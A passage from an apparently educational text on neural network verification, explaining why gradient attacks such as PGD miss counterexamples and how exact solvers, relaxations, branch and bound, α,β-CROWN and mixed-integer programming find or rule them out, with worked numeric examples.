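For the three-output example, the extra layers could compute ReLU(c₁) + ReLU(c₂) as the first output and a constant 0 as the second. The outputs are 0.5 and 0 at (0.6, 0.5), and both are 0 at every counterexample. The reduction makes existing attacks usable, but the search is no easier because the first output is the same sum of positive parts as before, so the attack can stall in the same way.

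*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that extra nodes can express any specification built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", for networks with piecewise-linear or sigmoid-like activations. However, the list of alternative ways to violate a property can grow quickly. If a counterexample must satisfy ten conditions of the form "A or B", the list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives. The nested margin for the same property is a maximum of ten minima and needs only 20 constraints.

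Agate, Shriver's entry in the 2026 competition, uses a similar transformation but combines all the subproblems into a single model, so one attack covers them all. Its results can't show whether this works better, because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, and the organisers counted 955 incorrect answers.

### Properties that link several inputs or networks

Some properties compare two runs. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. A counterexample is then a pair of inputs, x ≤ x′, and the attack searches over both. To turn this into a margin, we need a small allowance, since x = x′ would otherwise give a margin of zero and count as a violation. For the one-input example network, let the property be that the output never falls by 0.01 or more:

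h(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x) + 0.01

The property is false because f(0.7) = 0.9 and f(0.8) = −0.1. Suppose PGD starts from the pair (0.3, 0.6) with steps of 0.05. The slope of f is 1 at both points, so the attack moves x up and x′ down until they meet at 0.45. The next step would take x past x′, so projection moves both back to their average, 0.45. The attack is therefore stuck at a pair of identical inputs, where the margin is 0.01.

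Equivalence compares two networks on the same input, for example a network before and after someone rounds its weights to save memory. If the property requires the outputs to differ by less than δ, the margin is δ minus the largest difference between corresponding outputs. Take the example network and a copy in which the weight −11 has become −10. Their outputs differ by ReLU(x − 0.7), so with δ = 0.25 the counterexamples are the inputs from 0.95 to 1. Below 0.7 the networks agree, so the margin is constant and its gradient is zero. An attack that starts there has no direction to follow, and 70% of random starts fall in that region.

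The competition's original format, VNN-LIB 1.0, assumed a single network with one input and one output, so benchmark authors had to build such comparisons into the network itself. The LinearizeNN benchmark has output bounds that depend on the input, so its networks include an added connection that copies the input to the output. Roy and colleagues object to merging models because nobody deploys the merged file and solvers can't share bounds between copies of the same network. The second objection matters less to an attack, since backpropagation runs through both copies.

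A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can constrain values in hidden layers. An "equal-to" declaration marks two networks as the same model, which monotonicity properties require. "Isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Two ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2026 competition, with 50 instances each, were available only in the new format.

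| Tool | Monotonic: counterexamples | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| CORA | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| NNV | 50 | no result | no result |

The monotonic instances were probably easy to falsify. NNV, which starts by simulating a fixed number of inputs, solved all of them, and no tool proved any. The networks learned to imitate a lookup table, which doesn't require monotonic scores. The tools differed more on the isomorphic benchmark, where PyRAT proved 40 instances but found none of the four counterexamples that each of the other three tools found. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of either benchmark from the people who proposed them, so the results don't show how large a difference between networks counted as a violation.

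### Properties over several time steps

In 2022 Amir and colleagues, who verified networks that steer a robot, argued that gradient attacks are inadequate for properties spanning several time steps, because these properties impose linear equalities between inputs. Suppose a robot has seven distance sensors spaced 30 degrees apart and turns 30 degrees on the spot. Six of the seven new readings then equal old readings, shifted by one sensor. PGD, a gradient attack, treats the 14 readings from the two time steps as independent, so it would soon break these equalities.

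Substitution solves this by searching over only the eight readings that are free to vary and copying them into the 14 network inputs. Backpropagation adds up the gradients from every place where a reading appears. Projection also works, and if a step leaves two readings that should be equal at 0.2 and 0.6, it moves both to 0.4, the nearest valid choice. For general linear equalities combined with bounds, projection requires solving a small, standard optimisation problem. The competition allowed no tolerance on input constraints in 2026, which favours substitution because copies of one number are exactly equal, while a computed equality may be off by a rounding error.

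If a model of the system is available, even the equalities are unnecessary. Li and colleagues write the controller, the system's dynamics and the condition as one computation graph, which computes each state from the previous one. Only the starting state is free to vary, and the graph's output is the margin. For stability, one of their examples, a quantity V, similar to energy, has to fall at every step, so the margin is V before the step minus V after it.

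Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid the need for such a model by training a network on simulated runs to predict the system's state from its starting state, its control inputs and the elapsed time. They then use DNNF to reduce the safety property to robustness problems, and search for an unsafe run with FGSM, PGD or another attack. Because the trained network is only an approximation, they replay each candidate on the real system. If the real run is safe, they exclude that candidate and search again.

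Linear equalities are therefore no obstacle to gradient attacks, but the search gets harder as the number of steps grows. Slopes multiply along the run. With a slope of 10 at each of three steps, a change of 0.001 in the starting state moves the final state by 1, so a gradient step size that suits one part of the region overshoots in another. Li and colleagues note that gradient descent on such a graph is fast but typically finds only a local minimum. If the controller picks one of several actions, the next state also jumps whenever the choice changes, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Fixing the sequence of actions in advance removes the jumps but adds constraints. With three actions and ten steps, the chosen action must beat two others at every step, so 20 constraints must hold at once. The gradient of a plain maximum follows only one of them at a time, and the attack got stuck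 with just two in the three-output example.

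## Why do attacks miss counterexamples that exist?

When an attack finds nothing, the region it searched may contain no counterexamples, or the attack may have missed them. On the example network, every start below 0.7 leads to x = 0, away from the counterexamples around 0.8, and shorter steps don't change this. Only the 30% of starts above 0.7 lead to 0.8, so a single run fails 70% of the time even with well-chosen steps. Ten runs from independent random starts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

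### Wrong local minima

Ten restarts look like enough here, but only because the network has a single input. Take a larger network with d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output is the average of f over them:

F(x₁, ..., x_d) = (f(x₁) + ... + f(x_d)) / d

The slope of F in each input has the same sign as the slope of f there, so PGD with short steps moves every coordinate exactly as it would in the one-input network. A coordinate that starts below 0.7 ends at 0 and contributes 0.2 to the sum. One that starts above 0.7 ends at 0.8 and contributes −0.1. If k of the d coordinates start above 0.7, the attack ends at

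F = (0.2(d − k) − 0.1k) / d = 0.2 − 0.3k/d

This is zero or negative only if k is at least 2d/3. Each coordinate starts above 0.7 with probability 0.3, independently of the others, so k follows a binomial distribution and the share of successful starts is

P = Σ C(d, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k ≥ 2d/3

With five inputs, k must be 4 or 5, and P = 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031.

| Inputs | Coordinates that must start above 0.7 | Successful starts | Restarts for a 95% chance of success |
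|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.1% | 96 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.1% | 282 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.026% | about 11,500 |

Setting every coordinate to 0.8 gives an output of −0.1 however many inputs there are, so the property is false in every row. With 100 inputs, only about 3 in 10¹⁴ starts succeed, so restarting is no longer a realistic strategy.

The example is harder to attack than most real networks, because its inputs don't interact and each one has to land in the right place by itself. But the principle is general. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that the success rate of PGD from one random start equals the share of the region covered by the counterexamples' basin of attraction, which is the set of points from which descent leads to a counterexample. The size of the basin therefore matters more than the size of the violating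 region. In the one-input network, the basin covers 30% of the region, although counterexamples make up only 2% of it.

### Steps that are too long

A run can move toward the right minimum and still step over it, as the run from 0.73 did when it alternated between 0.78 and 0.83. The violating interval is 0.02 wide, so steps of at most 0.02 cannot jump over it.

More inputs tighten this limit because the errors add up. If an attack on the 20-input network starts with exactly 14 coordinates above 0.7, the lowest output it can reach is −0.01, and only if all 14 are close to 0.8 at the same time. The steps must shrink to about 0.003 to guarantee success.

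Long steps cause a second problem, because a gradient describes the network only while the same ReLUs stay on. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that a single FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs in a small CIFAR-10 network on or off. They then replaced ReLU and max pooling (a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small window) with smooth substitutes when computing the gradient. On one classifier of house numbers, this lowered the accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%. Accuracy under PGD, which takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%.

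### Zero or misleading gradients

Suppose the example network first rounds its input to the nearest tenth. The output then changes only in jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. Inputs between 0.75 and 0.85 round to 0.8 and are counterexamples, so PGD is equivalent to random sampling with a 10% chance of success per start.

A common remedy is to keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when computing the gradient. Attacks that start above 0.85 then move left until their input rounds to 0.8, which raises the success rate to 25%. Attacks that start below 0.75 still move in the wrong direction.

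The same thing happens in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision to save memory, and in the traffic-sign networks with sign activations. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such networks can look robust to simple gradient attacks while remaining easy to fool. An attacker can search without gradients, or attack a full-precision copy of the network and try the resulting inputs on the quantised one.

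Ordinary networks can also produce zero gradients, since cross-entropy flattens when a classifier is very confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in two convolutional networks trained on voting data, which often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1 in floating-point arithmetic. Lee and Chandrakasan found it in networks not designed to resist attacks. When an attack failed on an image, they retried with a loss that targets the second most likely class. They gave the original PGD as many random starts as the corrected version had evaluations, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference in results.

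| Network | Dataset | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after changing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| Same, with batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| VGG-11 | TinyImageNet | 7.94% | 4.10% |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training. In the second row, PGD failed to find counterexamples for about 6% of the images, although almost all of those images had counterexamples within the allowed distance of 4/255.

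#### Gradient masking

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a network's gradients are useless to an attack although counterexamples exist. Some defences cause it by design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three ways:

- **Shattered gradients**: the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients**: the defence randomises the network or its input, so the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next.
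- **Exploding or vanishing gradients**: the defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, and the slopes multiply until they are huge or close to zero.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper describes ways to get around each type of obfuscation.

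*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. When the attack was allowed to change the image by a large amount, 400 steps of PGD broke every compression model except Hyperprior. The researchers then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before. The gradient had therefore carried little useful information, and the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

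Gradient masking is hard to rule out. One warning sign is that an attack without access to the gradients beats an attack with access, which Lee and Chandrakasan observed on one of their undefended networks. Evaluators often check a list of five such signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list does not cover every case, so a defence that passes may still be masking its gradients.

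### The wrong loss

Sometimes an attack fails because it follows an accurate gradient of the wrong quantity. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Moving the input left makes one wrong class score highest, while moving it right raises the other wrong class's score but never above the correct class's. The margin compares the correct class with whichever wrong class scores higher, so half of all starts move right and fail. An attack with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, whereas two runs that each target a different wrong class always find a counterexample.

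To see how typical this is, they generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On those that had a counterexample, PGD with two restarts found one 96.2% of the time. The rate fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes could win. The lower rate is more relevant to a good classifier, because few wrong classes can win.

Running an attack once for each wrong class is guaranteed to find a counterexample, if there is one, for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, this method reduced accuracy to 88.36%, while ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings did slightly better, reducing it to 88.21%.

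An attack can also change its loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared PGD with one loss against PGD that switches between two or three. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy did better on some classifiers. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin loss always beat using either one alone, typically lowering robust accuracy by a little over one percentage point more.

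### Which failures does more computation cure?

More computation can mean longer runs or more of them, and the two help with different failures.

| Cause of failure | More steps | More restarts | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local minimum | no | yes, unless good starts are very rare | search smaller pieces of the region |
| Steps too long | only if the steps shrink | sometimes | automatic step sizes |
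| Zero or misleading gradients | no | little | a different loss, a substitute slope, search without gradients |
| Wrong loss | no | partly | one run per wrong class, several losses |

Running an attack for more steps directly fixes only slow progress. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy against a five-step PGD attack was 7.1%, compared with 0.1% for a network without the penalty, so it looked more robust. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1% too.

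Beyond that point, long runs add little. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value APGD reached. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how thorough an attack was. Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining compute for restarts.

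Adding restarts greatly improves the chance of finding a counterexample only when each restart's chance is small but not negligible. In the 20-input network, going from 10 restarts to 10,000 raises the probability from 0.3% to 93%, but in the 100-input network the same increase barely changes it.

### A missed "two"

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reported a case where PGD missed an existing counterexample in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to resist changes of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel, then attacked it on a handwritten "eight" from the test set. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, but the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight".

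The researchers then gave the same problem to a mixed-integer solver, an exact method that represents each ReLU's on or off state with a variable that is 1 or 0. The solver found an image that is within the same distance and that the network labels a "two".

To find out why PGD had failed, they plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the region, spanned by PGD's best attempt and the solver's counterexample. Two of the causes described above appear together. The counterexample lies in a corner of the slice, and projection makes the search bounce between the edges without reaching the corner unless the steps become very short. Over a large part of the slice, the gradient also points towards PGD's failed attempt and away from the counterexample.

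The input space has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and the slice shows only two directions, so this explanation is plausible but incomplete. Running the network on the solver's image confirms that the attack missed a real counterexample.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, contains networks trained to have counterexamples that attacks cannot find. It is meant to catch verifiers that claim to have proved false properties, and it exposed this error in three verifiers. The counterexamples must be hard to find because most verifiers run an attack first and would stop before attempting a proof if the attack succeeded.

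The construction has four steps.

1. Generate 20 random inputs, each with a random label from two classes. The inputs have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates.
2. For ten of them, choose a nearby point to become a counterexample. Each coordinate of this point differs from the original by 98% to 100% of ε, which places it near a corner of the region.
3. Train a network to label the chosen points incorrectly and everything else in the regions correctly.
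4. Attack the trained network and discard every planted case on which an attack succeeds.

The loss in step 3 is the sum of two parts. The first part acts on each planted point x_c and is, in terms of the margin,

max(0, h(x_c) + 0.01)

It becomes zero once the margin is −0.01 or lower, so training stops lowering the margin once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The second part is adversarial training, in which PGD searches every region for counterexamples, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps each, and training corrects the network's label for any it finds.

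The two parts work against each other, since one creates a violation and the other removes violations nearby. Zhou and colleagues needed two techniques to combine them, and tested each on one architecture in four settings. The first is the cap of 0.01, which keeps the planted points inconspicuous. When ordinary cross-entropy replaced it, an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the cap. The second is a memory of the attack points from the last 300 rounds of training, added because correcting only the newest points tended to undo earlier corrections. Without it, no counterexample stayed hidden.

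The final benchmark has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Neither AutoAttack nor PGD found 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, even though PGD used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradients per case. On 22 networks, the attacks missed at least seven of the ten counterexamples, while on one network they succeeded in all ten cases.

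For two networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated how far the planted points are from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for a convolutional network with ε = 0.5, and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. The default first step in α,β-CROWN's attack is ε/4, which is about 480 times the first distance and 70 times the second. Shorter steps alone would not be enough to find the planted points, because adversarial training repeatedly corrects the network's output at the points where attacks end up. This probably leaves few starting points from which the gradient leads to a planted point.

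### Does this happen in networks with nothing planted?

We can probably learn little from SoundnessBench about the networks people actually use. Its inputs are random numbers with random labels, the largest input has 75 coordinates, and the training deliberately hides the counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They compare their method to fuzzing, in which programmers feed artificial inputs to software to expose bugs. The 206 cases prove that millions of gradient steps can miss a counterexample, but we can't tell from them how often this happens in networks that weren't trained to hide counterexamples.

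Exact solvers can answer that question for small networks, because they find the counterexamples that an attack missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared a solver with PGD on the 10,000 MNIST test images. On a network trained to be robust at ε = 0.1, the solver found that 4.38% of the images were misclassified or had a counterexample, compared with 4.11% for PGD. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, the figures were 48.98% and 39.22%. Among images classified correctly before any change, PGD missed about 11% of those with a counterexample on the first network and 43% on the second.

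The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest counterexample was almost ε away. A counterexample close to the original image usually leaves room in the region for many others, and together they have a large basin of attraction, but one near the region's edge leaves little room. The paper suggested that training a network to have many counterexamples at distances close to ε would make it appear robust to PGD, and SoundnessBench plants its counterexamples at such distances.

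Both of these networks, like the one that misread the "eight", had been trained to be robust. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) tested attacks on two small MNIST networks without such training. For 50 images, it compared the smallest change each attack found with the true minimum from an exact solver. The paper's own attack, which solves the problem exactly on a selection of the network's linear patches, found the minimum for every image. The older, gradient-based attacks came close to the minimum on at most about 70% of the images, depending on the attack and the network. The change found by the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack was sometimes 45% larger than necessary. If ε lies between the true minimum and the distance an attack found, the region contains a counterexample that the attack has missed.

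On networks without robust training, such gaps rarely matter at the usual values of ε, because nearly every image has counterexamples well inside the region. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected PGD for zero gradients and switching ReLUs, their three CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 1.7% of the images correctly under attack, so the attack can have missed counterexamples on at most that share of the images. Misses are a bigger problem for networks trained to be robust, because their remaining counterexamples are fewer and closer to the edge of the region, and because people are most likely to want proofs for these networks.

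## How does an exact solver find a counterexample?

An exact solver handles whole groups of inputs at once, whereas an attack examines one at a time. The solver can do this because a ReLU network becomes linear once we fix every ReLU as on or off. In each such case, the margin is a linear function of the input, and the conditions that define the case (such as "this neuron's input is at least zero") are linear inequalities.

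Minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program (LP), which standard software routinely solves. If the lowest margin in a case is zero or negative, the input where it occurs is a counterexample. If the lowest margin is positive, or if no input satisfies all the inequalities, the case contains no counterexample.

The example network, f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8), has two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive, which gives four cases. Their outputs are a = ReLU(x − 0.7) and b = ReLU(x − 0.8).

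| a | b | Inputs | f(x) | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 + x | 0.2 at x = 0 |
| on | off | 0.7 to 0.8 | 7.9 − 10x | −0.1 at x = 0.8 |
| on | on | 0.8 to 1 | −8.1 + 10x | −0.1 at x = 0.8 |
| off | on | none | | |

Solving the LP for the second case gives x = 0.8, which refutes the property. Unlike a gradient-based attack, this method doesn't require choosing a starting point or step size.

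Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In a small region, though, many neurons are always on or always off, and only the others, the unstable neurons, add cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives this as one reason its solver could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For the unstable neurons, solvers need a way to settle many cases with one calculation.

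### Relaxations and spurious candidates

A relaxation is a simpler problem that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. Its lowest margin can't be higher than the network's, so if that margin is positive, the property holds. If it is zero or negative, the input where it occurs is only a candidate counterexample, and the solver has to run the network on that input to check it. The candidate is spurious if it breaks the property in the relaxation but not in the network.

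Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle. The triangle relaxation lets the neuron's output y be any value that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Minimising the margin under these inequalities requires an LP solver. CROWN, a method that needs less computation, keeps the upper edge but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, y ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. With one line above and one below each neuron, CROWN can substitute lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The result is one linear function of the input, and its lowest value over a box follows directly from the signs of its coefficients.

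On the whole region of the example, the input of neuron a ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, so the upper edge is a ≤ 0.3x. The output f falls as a rises, so a lower bound on f has to use this edge. It rises with b, so the bound uses b's lower line, which is b ≥ 0 if α = 0. Substituting both gives

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + x − 11·0.3x + 20·0 = 0.2 − 2.3x

The bound is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −2.1. The network's output there is 1.9, so this candidate is spurious.

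The triangle relaxation also requires b ≥ x − 0.8, so the bound stops falling once x passes 0.8. The bound's lowest value is −1.64, at x = 0.8. The network's output there is −0.1, so minimizing the bound finds a real counterexample before any splitting. The bound is far below −0.1 because the relaxation allows a = 0.24 at this input, where the true value of a is 0.1.

A third relaxation, which the solver Reluplex uses, limits a only by its largest possible value, 0.3.

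| Relaxation | Limit on a | Limit on b | Lowest value | Candidate | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ≤ 0.3 | b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.8 | −3.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lines, α = 0 | a ≤ 0.3x | b ≥ 0 | −2.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Triangle | a ≤ 0.3x | b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.8 | −1.64 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The triangle relaxation does equally well on the averaged networks from the previous section. Their inputs don't interact, which makes such networks easy for a relaxation but hard for an attack. Even with 100 inputs, where PGD is practically certain to fail, solving a single LP gives 0.8 for every input, which is a counterexample.

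### Branch and bound on the example network

When a relaxation neither proves the property nor yields a real counterexample, the solver splits the problem. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the general procedure. When the only question is whether a counterexample exists, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Start with the whole region as the only open case.
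2. Pick an open case and compute a lower bound on its margin.
3. If the bound is positive, discard the case.
4. Otherwise, run the network on a candidate. If the candidate is a real counterexample, stop and return sat.
5. If it is spurious, split the case into two smaller open cases.
6. Repeat from step 2. If no open case is left, return unsat.

A tool has to choose which case to examine next, how to split it and how to compute the bound. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier solvers, including Reluplex, are versions of this procedure that make these choices differently.

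Here is the example network solved with line bounds. The slope α is 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. This choice leaves the smaller gap between the line and the ReLU.

| Case | Lower bound on f(x) | Lowest value | True output there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.2 − 2.3x | −2.1 at x = 1 | 1.9 | spurious, split at 0.7 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 | 0.2 + x | 0.2 at x = 0 | 0.2 | proved |
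| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −8.1 + 10x | −1.1 at x = 0.7 | 0.9 | spurious, split at 0.8 |
| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 0.8 | 7.9 − 10x | −0.1 at x = 0.8 | −0.1 | counterexample |

In the third row, neuron a is on, so a = x − 0.7 exactly. The input of b ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, so the lower line has slope 1 and b ≥ x − 0.8. In the last row, both neurons are fixed and the bound is the network's own formula, so the candidate cannot be spurious. The solver stops there without examining the remaining case, 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 1.

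If the constant in the network is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same tree proves that no counterexample exists. Every bound rises by 0.2, but the root's bound is still negative at −1.9, and so is the right-hand case's at −0.9, so the solver still has to split twice. The lowest output is now 0.4 in the case from 0 to 0.7, and 0.1 in each of the cases on either side of 0.8. All three are positive, so the solver returns unsat, and the lowest margin in the region is 0.1.

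The order of the splits matters too. If the solver splits at 0.8 first, the left case has neuron b off and a ≤ 0.125x, which gives f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.375x. This bound is lowest at x = 0.8, where it equals −0.1. That point is a real counterexample, found after one split instead of two. With the constant 0.4, both halves have a lower bound of 0.1, so one split is also enough for the proof.

Solvers therefore spend some computation on choosing which neuron to split. Filtered smart branching, a rule that several tools use, shortlists splits using rough estimates, computes bounds for each, and picks the one that improves the bounds most. In the example, splitting at 0.7 leaves a case with a bound of −1.1, while splitting at 0.8 leaves no case with a bound below −0.1, so the rule would choose 0.8.

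### How α,β-CROWN gets tighter bounds without an LP solver

Substituting lines backwards through a network resembles backpropagation and, according to Li and colleagues, takes about as long. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of cases at once this way. LP solvers give tighter bounds but are hard to run on GPUs. α,β-CROWN recovers much of that tightness by tuning two sets of numbers, α and β.

The first set consists of the slopes α. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can use gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the highest one. At the root of the example, the bound for a general slope is

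f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 16α + (20α − 2.3)x

With α = 0.115, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is −1.64, the same as the triangle's. In the case 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 1, α = 0.5 gives −0.1, the exact minimum. With the constant 0.4, this bound becomes 0.1 and completes the proof without the second split. However, both of these lines are flat, so they don't single out any input as a candidate counterexample.

The second set, β, deals with the conditions that splits introduce. Splitting at 0.7 shortened the input interval, but in a larger network the condition "this neuron is on" usually involves many inputs or earlier neurons, so it can't be expressed as new limits on single inputs. Plain bound propagation doesn't use the condition. In the example, that would mean minimising −8.1 + 10x over the whole interval from 0 to 1. The minimum would be −8.1 at x = 0, an input that doesn't belong to the case.

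Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the condition into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier. Since x − 0.7 is never negative in this case, subtracting a positive multiple of it can only lower the bound:

f(x) ≥ −8.1 + 10x − β(x − 0.7), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 10, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −1.1, the same as with the shortened interval. The tool uses gradient ascent to find good values for both β and the slopes.

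This also helps with cases that contain no inputs. "Neuron a off, neuron b on" is one, because it requires x ≤ 0.7 and x ≥ 0.8. The network's formula for this case is −15.8 + 21x, and plain propagation reports a lowest value of −15.8 at x = 0, so the case stays open even though no ReLU is left to split. A multiplier of 21 on the condition x − 0.8 ≥ 0 raises the bound to 1, and the solver can discard the case. *Fast and Complete* (2020) studied the threat that empty cases pose to completeness in an earlier verifier built on fast bounds, and Wang and colleagues note that such verifiers needed a computationally heavy extra check to remove these cases.

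### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

The example has one input, so fixing neuron a is the same as cutting the input range at 0.7. With more inputs, the two operations differ. Splitting on a neuron makes that neuron exactly linear in both halves, while splitting on an input halves that input's range. Halving the range narrows the range of every neuron that depends on the input but may leave all of them unstable.

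Suppose a solver uses the same line bounds and the same rule for α, but splits the example's input range only at midpoints. It splits at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125, 0.78125 and 0.796875, and the last point is a counterexample with output −0.06875. It needs six splits because no midpoint falls on a kink. With the constant 0.4, it also needs six splits, and its proof consists of seven intervals.

With several inputs, the solver also has to choose which one to halve. The simplest choice is the one with the widest range. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound and halve the input with the largest product. In the third ACAS Xu property, the distance spans 300 feet and the angle 0.12 radians. If the coefficients were 0.001 per foot and 5 per radian, the products would be 0.3 and 0.6, so the solver would halve the angle.

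Bunel and colleagues see two advantages in splitting on inputs. It never creates an empty case, and narrowing the input ranges tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron may not tighten them in earlier layers. But splitting on inputs works badly when there are many of them. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, while halving each input of a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷². In a large network, the inputs are also only a small share of the places where a solver could split.

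Current tools mostly follow this division. In its parallel mode, the solver Marabou splits on inputs by default only if the network has at most ten inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, branches on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA splits on both at once.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming hands the search to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, together with four inequalities, known as big-M constraints:

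y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·δ
y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

For neuron a in the example, z = x − 0.7, l = −0.7 and u = 0.3. If δ = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and the second line then requires x ≤ 0.7. If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ x − 0.7. Combined with the second line, this gives a = x − 0.7, and the first line then requires x ≥ 0.7. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The optimiser runs its own branch and bound on the δ variables. It first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the four inequalities into the triangle relaxation. In the example, the first LP returns x = 0.8, a = 0.24 and δ = 0.8 for neuron a. This input is a real counterexample, but the optimiser doesn't run the network to check it, and the LP solution is not yet valid because δ must be 0 or 1. The optimiser can then branch on this δ. With δ = 0, the output is at least 0.2. With δ = 1,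 the lowest output is −0.1, at x = 0.8, with a = 0.1 and every constraint satisfied.

The limits l and u strongly affect the search. If we knew only that the input of neuron a lies between −1 and 1, the constraints would still be correct, but the bound at the root would drop from −1.64 to −5.05. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* first estimates the limits with interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of each term. It then solves LPs for tighter limits only for neurons that still look unstable, since a neuron that is always on or always off needs no δ.

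A mixed-integer program can encode more than single ReLUs. It can encode a maximum of several values by using one δ per value and requiring exactly one δ to be 1, so it can directly represent the nested margins of complicated properties. The optimiser can also minimise quantities other than the margin. For example, minimising the distance to the original image, with a wrong label as a constraint, gives the nearest counterexample.

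### Reluplex and Marabou: repair first, split later

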